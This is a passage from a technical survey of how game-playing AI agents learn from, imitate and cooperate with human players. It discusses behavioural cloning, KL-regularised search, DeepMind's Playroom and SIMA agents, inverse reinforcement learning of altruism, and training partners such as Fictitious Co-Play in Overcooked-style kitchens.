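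The bound assumes that the reward at each step is limited, as *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* mentions, so that no single mistake can lose an unlimited amount of reward. It also assumes that the error rate holds for new games by the same kind of players, because a clone that has memorised its recordings will have a misleadingly low error rate on them. The bound covers the case where the clone never recovers from a mistake. In Overcooked it often can recover, since delivering a soup brings the kitchen back to a common situation. Such games should come closer to the linear figure, and games in which one betrayal ends an alliance should come closer to the quadratic one.

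The direct remedy is to collect data where the clone goes wrong. Carroll and colleagues suggest regularly recording new games between people and the current agent, then retraining the clone on them. Another method, generative adversarial imitation learning, trains the clone while it plays the game. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the clone's play from the recordings, and the clone earns a reward whenever the discriminator classifies its play as human. This rewards the clone for getting back to situations that people usually reach. In Carroll and colleagues' preliminary experiments, however, plain cloning produced better human models than this method.

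### Starting from good play

A network that starts with random weights has to learn everything from the recordings, including that soup needs onions. Yang and colleagues argue that this wastes human data, because an agent can learn the basics by self-play. They assume that people are closer to playing well than to acting at random, so they first train a self-play agent, copy its weights into the clone, and then train the clone on the recordings. The self-play weights serve as a prior, an initial estimate of how people play, and training on the recordings corrects it.

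They tested this in kitchens randomly generated from about $10^{13}$ possible layouts. Designing an encoding by hand for so many layouts would have been difficult, so the network received the complete state of the game, which took 910 numbers instead of 64. With 32,000 steps of data, the plain clone never completed a delivery in the five test kitchens when paired with a copy of itself. The clone that started from self-play weights came much closer to the score of the player that both clones were copying.

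Yet the two clones predicted the player's actions about equally well. In the test kitchens, the plain clone had a cross-entropy of 1.60, and the one with the prior had a slightly worse 1.70. The plain clone got its low loss mainly by giving too much probability to "wait", the most common action. This improved its average without it learning how to finish a soup. A third version kept all the self-play layers fixed except the last, and reached 1.61 while still making deliveries.

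The test was easier than it could have been. Yang and colleagues used a simulated person instead of real ones so that they would know the correct policy. This simulated person planned each task efficiently but waited half the time, which is about the easiest behavior to learn for a network that can already plan. Yang and colleagues point out that their simulated person scored far below optimal, and that two noisier versions gave similar results in preliminary tests. Still, real players also forget the second pot or take the long way round, and the main experiment did not include those habits.

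A prior towards good play can also give the clone the wrong convention. If the self-play agent learned to walk clockwise round a ring-shaped kitchen and the recorded players go both ways, the clone will probably go clockwise in situations with few recordings. In a social dilemma, it isn't clear what the prior should be. If keeping everything is best for the individual but the recorded players returned half, starting from a selfish agent would make the clone less like the players the researcher wants to copy.

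### Searching without leaving human play

In board games, a program can strengthen a clone by looking ahead, estimating how well each move would turn out and preferring the better ones. If it considers only the payoff, it may choose moves that no person would expect or understand. KL-regularised search adds a penalty for departing from the clone, based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

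Write $\tau(a \mid s)$ for the clone's policy and $Q(s,a)$ for the payoff that the search expects from action $a$. The program looks for the policy that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\tau(\cdot \mid s)\big),$$

and the solution is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\tau(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big)}{\sum_{b} \tau(b \mid s)\,\exp\!\big(Q(s,b)/\lambda\big)}.$$

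A large $\lambda$ leaves the clone almost unchanged, and as $\lambda$ approaches zero the program picks the move with the highest payoff. The table gives a worked example for an invented position with three moves.

| Move | Expected payoff | Clone | $\lambda = 2$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual move | 1 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Common alternative | 2 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
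| Rare move | 4 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.54 |

At $\lambda = 1$, the program favours the better of the two familiar moves and still seldom plays the rare one, even though that move earns the highest reward. If the clone gives a move zero probability, the move stays at zero for every positive $\lambda$, so the formula cannot restore a convention that the clone has lost.

Yang and colleagues credit a 2022 paper by Jacob, Wu and colleagues with using this combination to make human models more realistic. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues then added the penalty to reinforcement learning for Diplomacy without messages. They also let $\lambda$ vary between simulated players, so that player types differ in how closely they follow the clone. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two versions of their agent had higher average scores than any person who played more than two games. Cicero used a related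 planning method to choose its moves and intentions. It scored more than twice the human average in its 40 games and finished in the top 10% of those who played more than once.

The 2022 Hanabi study used the idea to make a better clone, to train an agent that plays well with that clone, and to choose moves during the actual games. Experts played repeatedly with this agent and with one that had simply trained with an ordinary clone, and they did better with the first. These results suggest that human data and strong play are compatible, though they come from hobby games with large archives. A team with 76 recorded games would have a much less reliable $\tau$ to keep its agent close to.

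Later work kept the principle more than the search. Dizdarević and colleagues made their Hanabi proxies by cloning players' actions and then applying reinforcement learning with a penalty for deviating from the clone.

### DeepMind's Playroom agents

The largest experiments with direct imitation of paired players began with *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*. It used the Playroom, a simulated 3D room full of toys and furniture. One person, the "setter", received a prompt such as "Ask the other player to bring you one or more objects" and made up a specific instruction, which the other person, the "solver", carried out. The researchers recorded 610,608 of these episodes, about two years of play, in which setters gave 320,144 different instructions or questions.

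The agent saw the room as a small image, read the setter's words, and produced 15 actions a second, including mouse movements, key presses and a grab. Its network included a recurrent memory. The researchers trained it to play both roles but mostly tested it as a solver. They also trained it on two extra tasks that linked words to images, such as judging whether an instruction and a view of the room came from the same episode.

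Raters watched videos and judged whether the solver had done what the setter asked. Plain cloning succeeded 20% of the time. Adding the extra tasks raised this to 37%, and letting agents practise together with rewards from a discriminator raised it to 47%. The best version also practised with replays of recorded human setters and reached 57%. It did about as well with live human setters (59%), while human solvers succeeded more than 90% of the time. Because a replayed setter can't respond to the solver, the video tests left out requests to do two things in a row and requests to hand something over, which is one of the more cooperative tasks.

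The discriminator helped here, unlike in Carroll and colleagues' kitchen, but only when combined with cloning. On a simpler task, putting a named object on a bed, an agent trained with the discriminator but without cloning never improved on its random starting point. An untrained agent does almost nothing that looks human, so the discriminator's rewards give it little to learn from. Cloning makes its behavior human enough for those rewards to be useful.

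Each doubling of the dataset also improved scores on automatic tests by about the same amount. The agent could combine things it had learned separately. When the researchers removed every orange duck from the data but kept other orange objects and other ducks, the agent still handled orange ducks almost as well as before.

In *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2021) switched to a simulated house with several rooms and collected 2.94 years of play. The new agent, MIA, had no discriminator and learned by cloning and by matching words to images. It chose eight movements in a row before looking at the room again. People who played with MIA judged it successful a little over 70% of the time. The paper's abstract gives 75%, but according to the results section, that is MIA's success rate as a share of the human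 rate. These players were "non-adversarial", meaning that they didn't try to trip MIA up.

MIA had trouble with things missing from the recordings. At first it could not follow the instruction to "clear" a table, but it learned to do this almost perfectly after about an hour of human demonstrations. The team also found that stopping training when the loss on held-out games was lowest, a standard precaution against memorising, made the agent worse in every comparison. Together with the result for Yang and colleagues' plain clone, this is a good reason not to choose between clones by cross-entropy alone.

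Both agents still copied people's actions without any direct information about which ones had helped. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the same team asked people to watch recordings and mark the moments when the solver got closer to its goal or further from it. They collected about 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes. A reward model then learned a score $U$ for each moment, such that the probability of a person preferring a later moment $t'$ to an earlier moment $t$ is

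$$\sigma\big(U(x_{\le t'}) - U(x_{\le t})\big),$$

where $x_{\le t}$ is everything the solver has seen and read up to time $t$, and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. Comparing two moments of one episode is easier than comparing two episodes in which people asked for completely different things.

The agent began as a clone and then practised with recorded setters, earning a reward at each step equal to the change in $U$. The team kept the cloning loss on during this stage, which discouraged the agent from drifting away from human play, like the penalty in KL-regularised search. On a test of placing one object next to another, further cloning had stopped improving the success rate, but training with the reward roughly doubled it. With live human setters, the agent reached 92% or 93% of the human rate (the paper gives both figures). Agents trained on hand-written rewards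 instead did well on the automatic tests but struggled with people.

*SIMA 2* (2025), by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, continues this work in commercial video games such as *Valheim* and *No Man's Sky*. The Playhouse, the environment from the earlier studies, is still one of its training worlds, and recordings of people following instructions still make up most of its training data. The agent sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse, as a person would. The main change is that the team started with Gemini Flash-Lite, an existing model that handles text and images, rather than an untrained network. They trained it on a mixture of gameplay and the kind of data Gemini had been trained on before, and found this mixture crucial for keeping the model's ability to reason and hold a conversation.

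SIMA 2 can also learn in an unfamiliar game without new human recordings. One Gemini model sets tasks, and another scores the agent's attempts, which human raters did in the 2022 study. This reduces the need for new players, but the agent's behaviour then depends on a model's scores as well as on people's judgements of success.

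## Inferring what players value from how they play

A clone that learned to hand over onions in one kitchen may stop doing so when the bridge moves to another wall, because the recordings contain only what people did in the old kitchen. Researchers try to solve this problem with inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates what the players wanted. If people walked to the bridge because they wanted the other cook to have an onion, an agent with the same aim can find its own route in a kitchen that nobody has played.

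### Guess, play, compare, correct

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning repeats four steps:

1. Guess a reward for each state of the game.
2. Train a policy to earn that reward.
3. Count how often the policy visits each state, and compare this with the recorded players' visits.
4. Raise the reward of states that the players visited more often than the policy did, and lower the reward of states that they visited less often.

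The loop ends when the two sets of counts roughly match.

The rule for correcting the reward follows from an assumption about how people choose. Let a path $\zeta$ be a stretch of play, such as carrying one onion from the store to the pot, and let $R(\zeta)$ be the sum of the rewards of the states along it. The method assumes that people take a path with probability

$$P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{R(\zeta)}}{\sum_{\zeta'} e^{R(\zeta')}},$$

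so they usually take good paths and sometimes take bad ones. As *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains, this is the distribution with the highest entropy among those that reproduce the players' average behaviour. In other words, it assumes as little as possible beyond the data.

The best reward is then the one that makes the $m$ recorded paths most probable. Their average log-probability is

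$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} R(\zeta_i) - \ln \sum_{\zeta'} e^{R(\zeta')}.$$

Suppose the program slightly raises the reward $r(s)$ of a single state. The first term grows in proportion to the players' average number of visits to that state, $\mu_D(s)$. The second grows in proportion to the number of visits the current policy makes on average, $\mathbb{E}[\mu(s)]$. The gradient is the difference between them:

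$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r(s)} = \mu_D(s) - \mathbb{E}[\mu(s)].$$

For example, suppose players holding an onion take it to their own pot 80% of the time and to the bridge 20% of the time. If the program starts with equal rewards, its policy picks each place half the time. The gradient is $0.8 - 0.5 = +0.3$ for the pot and $0.2 - 0.5 = -0.3$ for the bridge, so the pot's reward goes up and the bridge's goes down. The rewards stop changing when the pot's is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ higher than the bridge's, because the policy then picks the pot 80% of the time, as the players do.

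In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of features such as "there is an onion in the pot". *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) replaces the sum with a neural network and trains it using the difference between how often players visit each state and how often the model predicts they will as the error signal.

The formula for $P(\zeta)$ works when the result of each action is certain. When chance plays a part, it treats lucky outcomes as if players had chosen them. A later version, maximum causal entropy, lets each choice depend only on what has happened so far. Gleave and Toyer (2022) called it the most popular formulation at the time in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

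This takes much more computing than behavioural cloning because the program has to train a new policy after every correction. But the policy gets practice that a plain clone lacks. If it gets stuck in a corner where people never stood, the program counts more visits there than people made, and the next correction makes the corner less attractive.

### Many rewards fit the same play

In the example, rewards of 0 for the bridge and 1.39 for the pot produce the same policy as rewards of 5 and 6.39, so the program could choose either pair. It also can't distinguish players who care a lot but choose erratically from players who care less and choose carefully. If the program assumed that people always play perfectly, even a reward of zero everywhere would fit, because every path would then be equally good. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the maximum-entropy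 principle as a way to choose the least committal of the rewards that match the data. The principle gives the program a rule for choosing a reward, but the players may not have had that reward in mind.

Other changes to the reward are harder to spot. Suppose a cook earns 10 points per soup. Now add 3 points whenever the cook picks up an onion, and take 3 away whenever the cook lets go of one. The cook lets go of every onion sooner or later, so the total stays the same and so does the best way to play. Yet somebody who read the second reward would conclude that the cook enjoys holding onions. In general, for any function $\phi$ of the state, adding $\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)$ to the reward at each step changes the total by

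$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)\big) = \phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0),$$

which depends only on how the game starts and ends.

People's motives are ambiguous too. A cook who leaves an onion on the bridge may want the other cook to do well, want the requests for help to stop, think the layout is unfair, or hope for a favour later. All of these motives lead to the same action in the recorded kitchen, but they lead to different behaviour in a game where nobody asks for help or can return a favour. More recordings from the same kitchen would not show which motive the players had, so an agent that has learned the wrong one may look perfect there and reveal the error only in a different setting.

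### Two groups in the onion-sharing kitchen

Oliveira and colleagues used this method to learn how generous their White and Latino participants were in the kitchen with the cooperation bridge. Each of the 300 people played three one-minute rounds with a bot, without knowing it was a bot. In Rounds 1 and 3, the participant had the convenient side of the kitchen, and the bot called for help by putting an exclamation mark on the bridge whenever it walked past empty-handed. In Round 2, they swapped sides, and the participant was randomly paired with either a bot that shared its onions or one that never did.

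In Round 1, the Latino participants gave away more onions per soup than the White participants (0.24 against 0.14, $p < .001$). The gap was statistically significant only in that round. The White group also had a larger share of women, who gave away less than men in this sample. Participants who met the helpful bot in Round 2 gave away about twice as much in Round 3 as in Round 1, while those who met the selfish bot barely changed. One minute with a helpful partner therefore seems to have affected giving at least as much as group membership did.

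Participants received $2.00 for about ten minutes, however many soups they delivered. Oliveira and colleagues say the flat payment may have widened the gap between the groups.

They used only Round 1 for training. They cut the recordings into traces, each starting when a participant picked up an onion and ending when the participant put it on the bridge or in their own pot. They also removed the moments when the participant stood still. This gave 2,958 traces, of which 476 ended at the bridge.

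These counts are hard to reconcile with the averages. A soup takes three onions, so the 2,482 onions that went into pots could make at most 827 soups, and 476 shared onions would be at least 0.58 per soup. The reported averages are closer to 16%, the share of all onions that people gave away. Perhaps much of the sharing came from people who never delivered a soup. Otherwise, the measure's name probably doesn't describe it quite accurately.

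Oliveira and colleagues trained one reward network on the Latino traces and one on the White traces. For comparison, they trained a third on only the traces that ended in sharing and a fourth on only those that did not. Each network received 18 numbers describing the state of the game:

- the agent's position relative to the onion store, the bridge and the stove (six numbers);
- the direction it faces (four);
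- its place on the shortest path to the stove, if it is carrying an onion along it (four);
- whether there is an onion on the bridge, whether there are onions in the pot, whether the agent has an onion, and whether the other cook has one (four).

The researchers chose these features by hand and adjusted them based on the training results, so the networks only had to learn how much the bridge or the other cook's onion mattered. Of the features that Oliveira and colleagues singled out, both groups' networks assigned a high value to onions in the pot. The Latino network assigned more value than the White one to an onion on the bridge and to the other cook holding an onion. Putting an onion on the bridge often leads to the other cook holding it, so it is hard to tell from the recordings which of these outcomes the players cared about.

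To compare the networks, Oliveira and colleagues calculated a sharing ratio. They rescaled the learned reward at each step, averaged it along the paths that end at the bridge, and divided this by the same average for the paths that end at the pot:

$$\text{sharing ratio} = \frac{\text{average reward per step when sharing}}{\text{average reward per step when cooking}}.$$

The agent trained only on sharing had the highest ratio, followed by the Latino, White and non-sharing agents. The ratio measures how much weight the learned reward gives to sharing, not how many onions an agent hands over. Each network also represents a group average, so it has the same problem as a pooled clone.

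Oliveira and colleagues then moved the players, the onion store and the counters to make six new layouts, and used the learned rewards there without further training. Sharing takes fewer steps than cooking in three of these layouts, more in two, and about as many in one. The Latino agent had the higher ratio in all six. A plain clone could well have failed to do this. But the researchers compared the agents only with each other. If people had played the new layouts, the researchers could have checked whether the agents' generosity changed with the length of the walk as people's does.

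### From onions to money

The more ambitious test replaced the kitchen game with one called "keep or donate". The agent starts with 5 units of money and another player starts with 2. At each of 100 steps, both pay an expense of 1 unit (80% of the time) or 2 units (20%). Every 6, 8 or 10 steps, the agent receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units, and the other player receives 2. At each step, the agent either keeps its money or donates 1 unit.

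On average, the agent earns 1.25 units per step and has expenses of 1.2, so it has almost nothing to spare. The other player has the same expenses but earns about 0.25, so without help it will be broke most of the time.

To carry over what the agents had learned, Oliveira and colleagues treated onions as one example of a resource. They turned "other agent has onion" into "other agent has the resource" and "onions in pot" into "I have the resource". If $X$ is the agent's balance, $Y$ is the other player's, and $w$ is the learned weight on the other's welfare, the reward at each step is

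$$\mathbf{1}[X>0] + w\,\mathbf{1}[Y>0] - \mathbf{1}[X=0],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The last term is a penalty for running out of money, which the researchers added themselves. The weight $w$ was 0.08 for the White agent and 0.27 for the Latino agent.

A one-step approximation gives a feel for these numbers. Suppose a gift keeps the other player solvent for one more step, which is worth $w$ to the agent. If the agent runs out of money, it loses the 1 it gets for having some and pays the penalty of 1, so running out costs 2. When the gift raises the agent's risk of running out by $\Delta p$, giving pays if

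$$w > 2\,\Delta p, \quad\text{or}\quad \Delta p < \frac{w}{2}.$$

| Agent trained on | Weight on the other's welfare | Gives if the added risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sharing traces | 0 | Never gives |
| White participants | 0.08 | 4% |
| Latino participants | 0.27 | 13.5% |
| Sharing traces | 1 | 50% |

If they look only one step ahead, the White and Latino agents make the same choices. When an agent has 3 units, a gift raises its risk of running out at the next expense from 0 to 20%, which is too much for either agent. With 4 or more, there is no immediate risk, so both should give. Their choices differ when they look several steps ahead. Suppose the agent has 6 units and must pay three expenses before its next salary. A gift raises its risk of running out from 0.8% to 10.4%. This increase of 9.6 percentage points is acceptable at a weight of 0.27 but not at 0.08.

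(The real agents had a harder problem than this, because they saw only the two balances and didn't know when the next salary was due. They learned their policies over 100,000 practice games.)

As expected, the Latino agent donated more often than the White agent, and it still did when the researchers doubled the length of the game or changed the probabilities of the expenses. In the examples shown, the agents tended to give when they had plenty and the other player had nothing.

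This is doubtful evidence of generalisation. An agent with a weight of 0.27 can be expected to give more than one with a weight of 0.08 in almost any game with this reward. The difficult step was recognising that an onion in the other cook's hands corresponds to money in the other player's account, and the researchers did that for the agents. They used "onions in pot" for the agent's own resource, although "agent has onion" was on the list and looks like the natural match for "other agent has onion". Matching the features that way could have given different weights. Each group also has only one learned reward, so it isn't clear how much 0.08 and 0.27 would change with a different sample of the same size.

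The main limitation is that no human group played the donation game, so the experiment's prediction that Latino participants would donate more than White participants is untested. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the agent would be culturally misaligned if people's donations did not match the prediction.

The researchers describe the work as a proof of concept. In a statement from the University of Washington, the senior author, Rajesh Rao, said he thinks the approach would scale with more, and more varied, data from each culture. That is a fair defence of the kitchen result, where the method recovered a real difference between two sets of recordings from a small amount of play. It is a weaker defence of the donation result, because a thousand more participants in the same kitchen would make the weights more precise without showing whether people who share onions also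 share money. The same people would have to play both games to show that.

### Separating altruism from private motives

A player who leaves an onion on the bridge may care about the other cook or may have a private reason. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) shows that changing a player's partners can tell these motives apart.

Suppose Ana keeps passing onions to Ben, who loves delivering soup. She may want Ben to be happy, or she may just like having a clear counter. If she still passes onions when she works with Carla, who doesn't care about soup, the clear counter is the better explanation. If she stops, she was probably doing it for Ben.

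In their model, player $i$ in a group of $n$ has a private reward $r_i$ and an altruism weight $w_i$, and acts to maximise

$$R_i = r_i + \frac{w_i}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq i} r_k.$$

A weight of 0 means the player is purely selfish. A weight of 1 means the player values the others' average welfare as much as their own, and a negative weight means the player gains from harming the others.

Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that recordings of one group can leave the players' private rewards ambiguous, as in the example about picking up onions, even if the researcher already knows every altruism weight. But if one more player is added and the players are regrouped so that each appears in two different groups, the recordings determine every altruism weight exactly and every private reward up to a constant. For a two-player game, three people are enough if they play in all three possible pairs.

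The proof holds only if changing partners makes enough of a difference to what follows from the player's own moves. If Ben and Carla behave identically, the second pairing adds no information. Villin and Dimitrakakis admit that this condition is hard to verify in practice. The proof also assumes that the researcher knows each group's policies perfectly and that the players have settled into an equilibrium in which better actions are more likely.

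For real recordings, they developed a method that doesn't require an exact equilibrium. It first estimates which policies could have produced the recordings, then favours rewards under which those policies come close to the players' best responses. They tested it in a small Overcooked kitchen with three simulated chefs, working two at a time. One chef was rewarded for delivering soup, one for cooking it, and one for both. All three were selfish or slightly hostile, with altruism weights between −0.25 and 0.

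Each method received 1,000 recordings, either from a single pair or divided among all three pairs. The researchers then replaced one chef with an AI partner, which they set to many levels of altruism, from very hostile to very generous. They compared it with an ideal partner that knew the true rewards. In the table, 0 is perfect and 1 is equivalent to random guessing.

| Method | Error in altruism weights | Error in the AI partner's play | Error in the other chef's payoff |
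|---|---|---|---|
| New method, three pairs | 0.008 | 0.082 | 0.025 |
| New method, one pair | 0.076 | 0.340 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, an earlier method | 0.080 | 0.254 | 0.450 |
| Behavioural cloning | – | 0.188 | 0.548 |

With three pairs, the method could produce a generous partner even though its training data included no generous chefs. With MAMQL, increasing the AI partner's altruism didn't help the other chef and sometimes made things worse, presumably because the partner was pursuing something the chef didn't want. Cloning copied the ideal partner's play more closely than either method that learned a reward from one pair, so learning a reward that mixes up motives can be worse than learning no reward.

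Data from one group can sometimes be enough for a useful estimate of players' altruism. In randomly generated three-player games, a simpler method that assumes the players are in equilibrium had an altruism error of 0.059 with one group and 0.040 with four. But the simulated players in those games were in equilibrium, and human players may not be.

All of the demonstrations came from simulated players, and real people would break some of the model's other assumptions. The model gives each player a fixed altruism weight, whoever the partner is, but in the onion-sharing experiment, people who had just received help became about twice as generous. The model also assumes that each player knows what the others want, which is plausible for old colleagues but not for strangers on a crowdwork site.

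Still, the idea suggests an improvement to experiments like the one by Oliveira and colleagues, where everyone in Round 1 faced the same bot with the same need. Researchers could pair each participant with one bot that is short of onions and another that has plenty. Anyone who gives equally to both is probably not responding to the bots' needs.

### Writing norms into the reward

Another approach is to study what distinguishes good human games from bad ones, and then reward an agent for playing like the good ones. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a game in which a pedestrian and a driver approach the same crossing. Each player can only speed up or slow down. Both start with 50 points and lose some whenever they change speed. The first to cross gains 50 points. If they collide, the driver ends up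 with −100 and the pedestrian with −150.

The researchers recruited 96 adults, with equal numbers of men and women and of people under and over 30. Participants came in groups of three. In each trial, two members of a group played each other while the third played a simple bot, and nobody knew who their opponent was. Pay depended on each participant's final ranking. The study produced 3,456 games between people, each lasting about six seconds.

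Yang, Liu and colleagues sorted the games by the two players' combined score and found three differences between the good and the bad ones:

- **Outcome predictability.** In good games, it soon became clear who would go first. The researchers trained a network to predict the probabilities of the three outcomes (pedestrian first, car first, collision) and measured the uncertainty as $h = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$.
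- **Value alignment.** One player pressed ahead while the other gave way. The researchers gave each player an angle from 0° (selfish) to 90° (altruistic), based mainly on how fast each had been moving. In good games the two angles soon added up to about 90°. If both players raced, the sum was lower, and if both held back, it was higher.
- **Advantage awareness.** The player who started closer or faster usually went first, and in an even position the car usually did.

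The researchers call these principles social norms. The term may be too strong, because they didn't ask the players what anyone ought to do or whether they disapproved of someone who pushed ahead. The recordings show only that games with these features went better.

Most of the study used the principles as written instructions for language models. Those models were too slow for a six-second game, so the researchers trained small networks to copy their decisions and had 24 new people play with the networks. With the norm instructions, the two players' total score was 43% higher than in games between people, and nearly four times as high as with a plain description of the task. But much of this gain came from avoiding collisions. The norm instructions did only 12% better than a simpler prompt that told the model to prioritize avoiding a collision over going first.

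The researchers also trained clones on the human games, but in games among artificial players, none did as well as the agent with the norm instructions. The clone trained only on the best human games did worse than those trained on a wider range, probably because its training data included no recoveries from a bad start. Yang, Liu and colleagues conclude that imitation cannot recover the logic of human coordination. Their experiments support a narrower conclusion, because the researchers tested only one kind of small network and did not try inverse reinforcement learning.

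In a further experiment, they put the norms into the reward itself. Two agents started as copies of the same clone and trained by reinforcement learning against the same pool of artificial opponents. The first agent's reward combined progress, its expected and actual score, and penalties for changing speed and risking a collision. The second agent's reward was

$$r_{\text{norm}} = r_{\text{base}} + 0.010\,\frac{\Delta W}{100} - 0.010\,\max(0,\, E - 5.27) - 0.020\,\frac{|S - 90|}{90}.$$

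Here $\Delta W$ is the change in the two players' expected combined score, $E$ is the uncertainty accumulated so far, and $S$ is the sum of the two angles. The threshold of 5.27 separates the best human games from the rest. The human recordings helped the researchers choose these terms, but no algorithm inferred the reward from the recordings. The researchers set the size of each term by trying different values.

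During training, the predicted collision probability settled at about 5% for the agent with the norm terms and 15% for the agent without them. In a tournament of ten artificial policies, the agent with the norm terms had the highest average score, both for itself and for the two players together. The agent without them scored fairly well for itself, but its opponents did badly.

It is hard to say how much of this the norms explain, because the norm agent also had twice the penalty for risking a collision (0.030 against 0.015) and a smaller reward for progress. Either change could make it more careful. The welfare term rewards a higher combined score, which could be a goal for any cooperative agent, with or without norms. Although the researchers describe the reward as covering all three principles, the formula has no separate term for advantage awareness. Training more agents with the same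 collision penalty and adding one norm term at a time would show which parts matter. The reward-trained agents also played only against artificial opponents, so the results with the 24 people apply to the version built from written instructions.

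## Using copied players to train a cooperative agent

A clone typically cooks no better than the people it copied. An agent that trains with the clone doesn't have this limit, because it learns from the score instead of the recordings. It can learn which mistakes the clone tends to make and plan its own work around them.

### Training with a fixed clone

Researchers first fit a clone to recorded games. They then stop updating it and put it into the game as the second player. A new agent plays many games with the clone and adjusts its policy by reinforcement learning to raise the shared score. If $\hat\pi_H(b \mid s)$ is the clone's probability of taking action $b$ in state $s$, and the agent takes action $a$, the next state is $s'$ with probability

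$$\hat P(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_b \hat\pi_H(b \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a,b),$$

where $P$ stands for the rules of the game. For the agent, the clone is now just another part of the kitchen, like the time a soup takes to cook, so standard methods for one-player games work. The clone has to stay fixed. If it also learned from the score, the two would drift into a convention of their own, as in self-play.

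When Carroll and colleagues trained agents with a competent clone from the start, the agents in most kitchens learned to let the clone do all the cooking. This is probably because an untrained agent still scores points if it stands aside, but mostly gets in the way if it tries to help. The team therefore started with self-play and gradually replaced the agent's copy of itself with the clone. In the cramped kitchen, the agent trained only by self-play for 500,000 steps, and the share of self-play then fell steadily to zero at 3 million steps. Agents didn't need this preparation in the kitchen where neither cook can deliver a soup alone, since an idle agent scores nothing there.

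### What the clone-trained agent gained

Carroll and colleagues compared this agent with the clone itself and with two agents trained without human data, one by self-play and the other in a population of three agents that played with each other. Each agent played with the held-out human proxy. The team also trained a reference agent directly with the proxy, to see how well an agent could do with a perfect model of its partner.

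The two agents trained without human data scored very well when paired with agents like themselves, but with the proxy they had difficulty matching even the clone's score. The clone-trained agent did better than both and came closer to the reference agent. Some of the drop from self-play scores is unavoidable, because the proxy plays worse than a self-play agent. But the reference agent had the same partner and scored much higher, so the partner's weakness doesn't explain the whole drop.

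In the test with real people, 60 participants each played all five kitchens with one of three agents: the self-play agent, the population agent or the clone-trained agent. The clone-trained agent scored higher than both of the other agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better one in the other two. Its overall advantage over the population agent was significant ($p < .01$) with or without the games in which people hardly tried to cook. The same was not true of its advantage over the self-play agent. In some kitchens, people paired with the clone-trained agent outscored pairs of people. The clone itself played only with the proxy, so the study doesn't show how it would have ranked with people.

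Carroll and colleagues also describe how the agents behaved, though they call these observations speculative. In the kitchen where each cook is better placed for a different job, the self-play agents used only the top pot. People used both, so the agent stood waiting for the person to serve the top soup while the person was filling the bottom pot. The clone-trained agent used both pots. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the agents without human data usually acted as if everyone would move in one direction during a given part of the job, and they kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The clone-trained agent kept to the shorter route when fetching a finished soup, but it tended to follow the person's direction when carrying onions.

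Carroll and colleagues note that the clone predicted real people much less well than it predicted the proxy, yet training with it still made the agent a better partner. The clone was a better model of people than the self-play agents were, which may have been enough. An agent can benefit from learning that people use both pots, even if it can't predict every step they take. Prediction errors do more harm to a method that relies on exact predictions. The planning agents that got stuck in loops were using the practice clone to predict the proxy's moves, and planning worked much better with the proxy's own policy.

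Another possible explanation is that clones act more randomly than self-play agents, so an agent that trains with one encounters a wider range of situations. This variety may have helped, regardless of whether the clone's habits came from people. Carroll and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because the population agent also trained with several partners and still did badly. But a population of three similar agents is a weak test of variety. They accept that training in a sufficiently wide range of situations might recover most of the lost performance, and they suggest training a single agent to work in any kitchen.

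### Training without human data

If self-play fails because the agent only ever meets one kind of partner, training it with many artificial partners might be enough. Strouse, McKee and colleagues made the case for this variety in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), with a method called Fictitious Co-Play. Such methods are appealing because recordings of human play are expensive and slow to collect, especially for complicated tasks, and can raise privacy problems, as Yu, Gao and colleagues explain in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023).

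Fictitious Co-Play has two stages. Researchers first train several agents separately by self-play, each from a different random starting point, so that the agents may settle on different conventions. They also save earlier versions of each agent to stand in for less skilled partners. In the second stage, they freeze this pool of agents and train a new agent with a partner drawn from it at random for each game.

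The new agent has to work out during the game which kind of partner it has met, so it needs memory. In the driving game from the first section, suppose half the pool drives on the left, half drives on the right, and the agent meets the same driver ten times. Without memory, it averages 5 points. With memory, it can guess the first time and then choose the side the other driver used, which averages 9.5. It can learn to do this without recordings, provided the pool contains the conventions that people use.

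Yu and colleagues object that every partner in such a pool tries to maximise the game's score, while people may have other preferences. They built a kitchen where customers accept soups made of three onions or three tomatoes, but tomatoes take many extra steps to fetch. All the partners trained by Fictitious Co-Play made only onion soup, and so did the agent that trained with them. When a person started a tomato soup, the agent added onions, which made the soup worthless.

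Their alternative, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, gives each training partner a private reward,

$$R_w(s,a,b) = \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(s,a,b),$$

where $\phi_i$ records whether an event such as picking up a tomato has just happened, and $w_i$ is how much the partner likes or dislikes it. The researchers draw the weights at random. They then train each partner to maximise its private reward while the player beside it maximises the game's score. After removing partners that behave almost identically, they train the final agent to earn the highest game score with the rest. One partner might love tomatoes, and another might avoid delivering soup.

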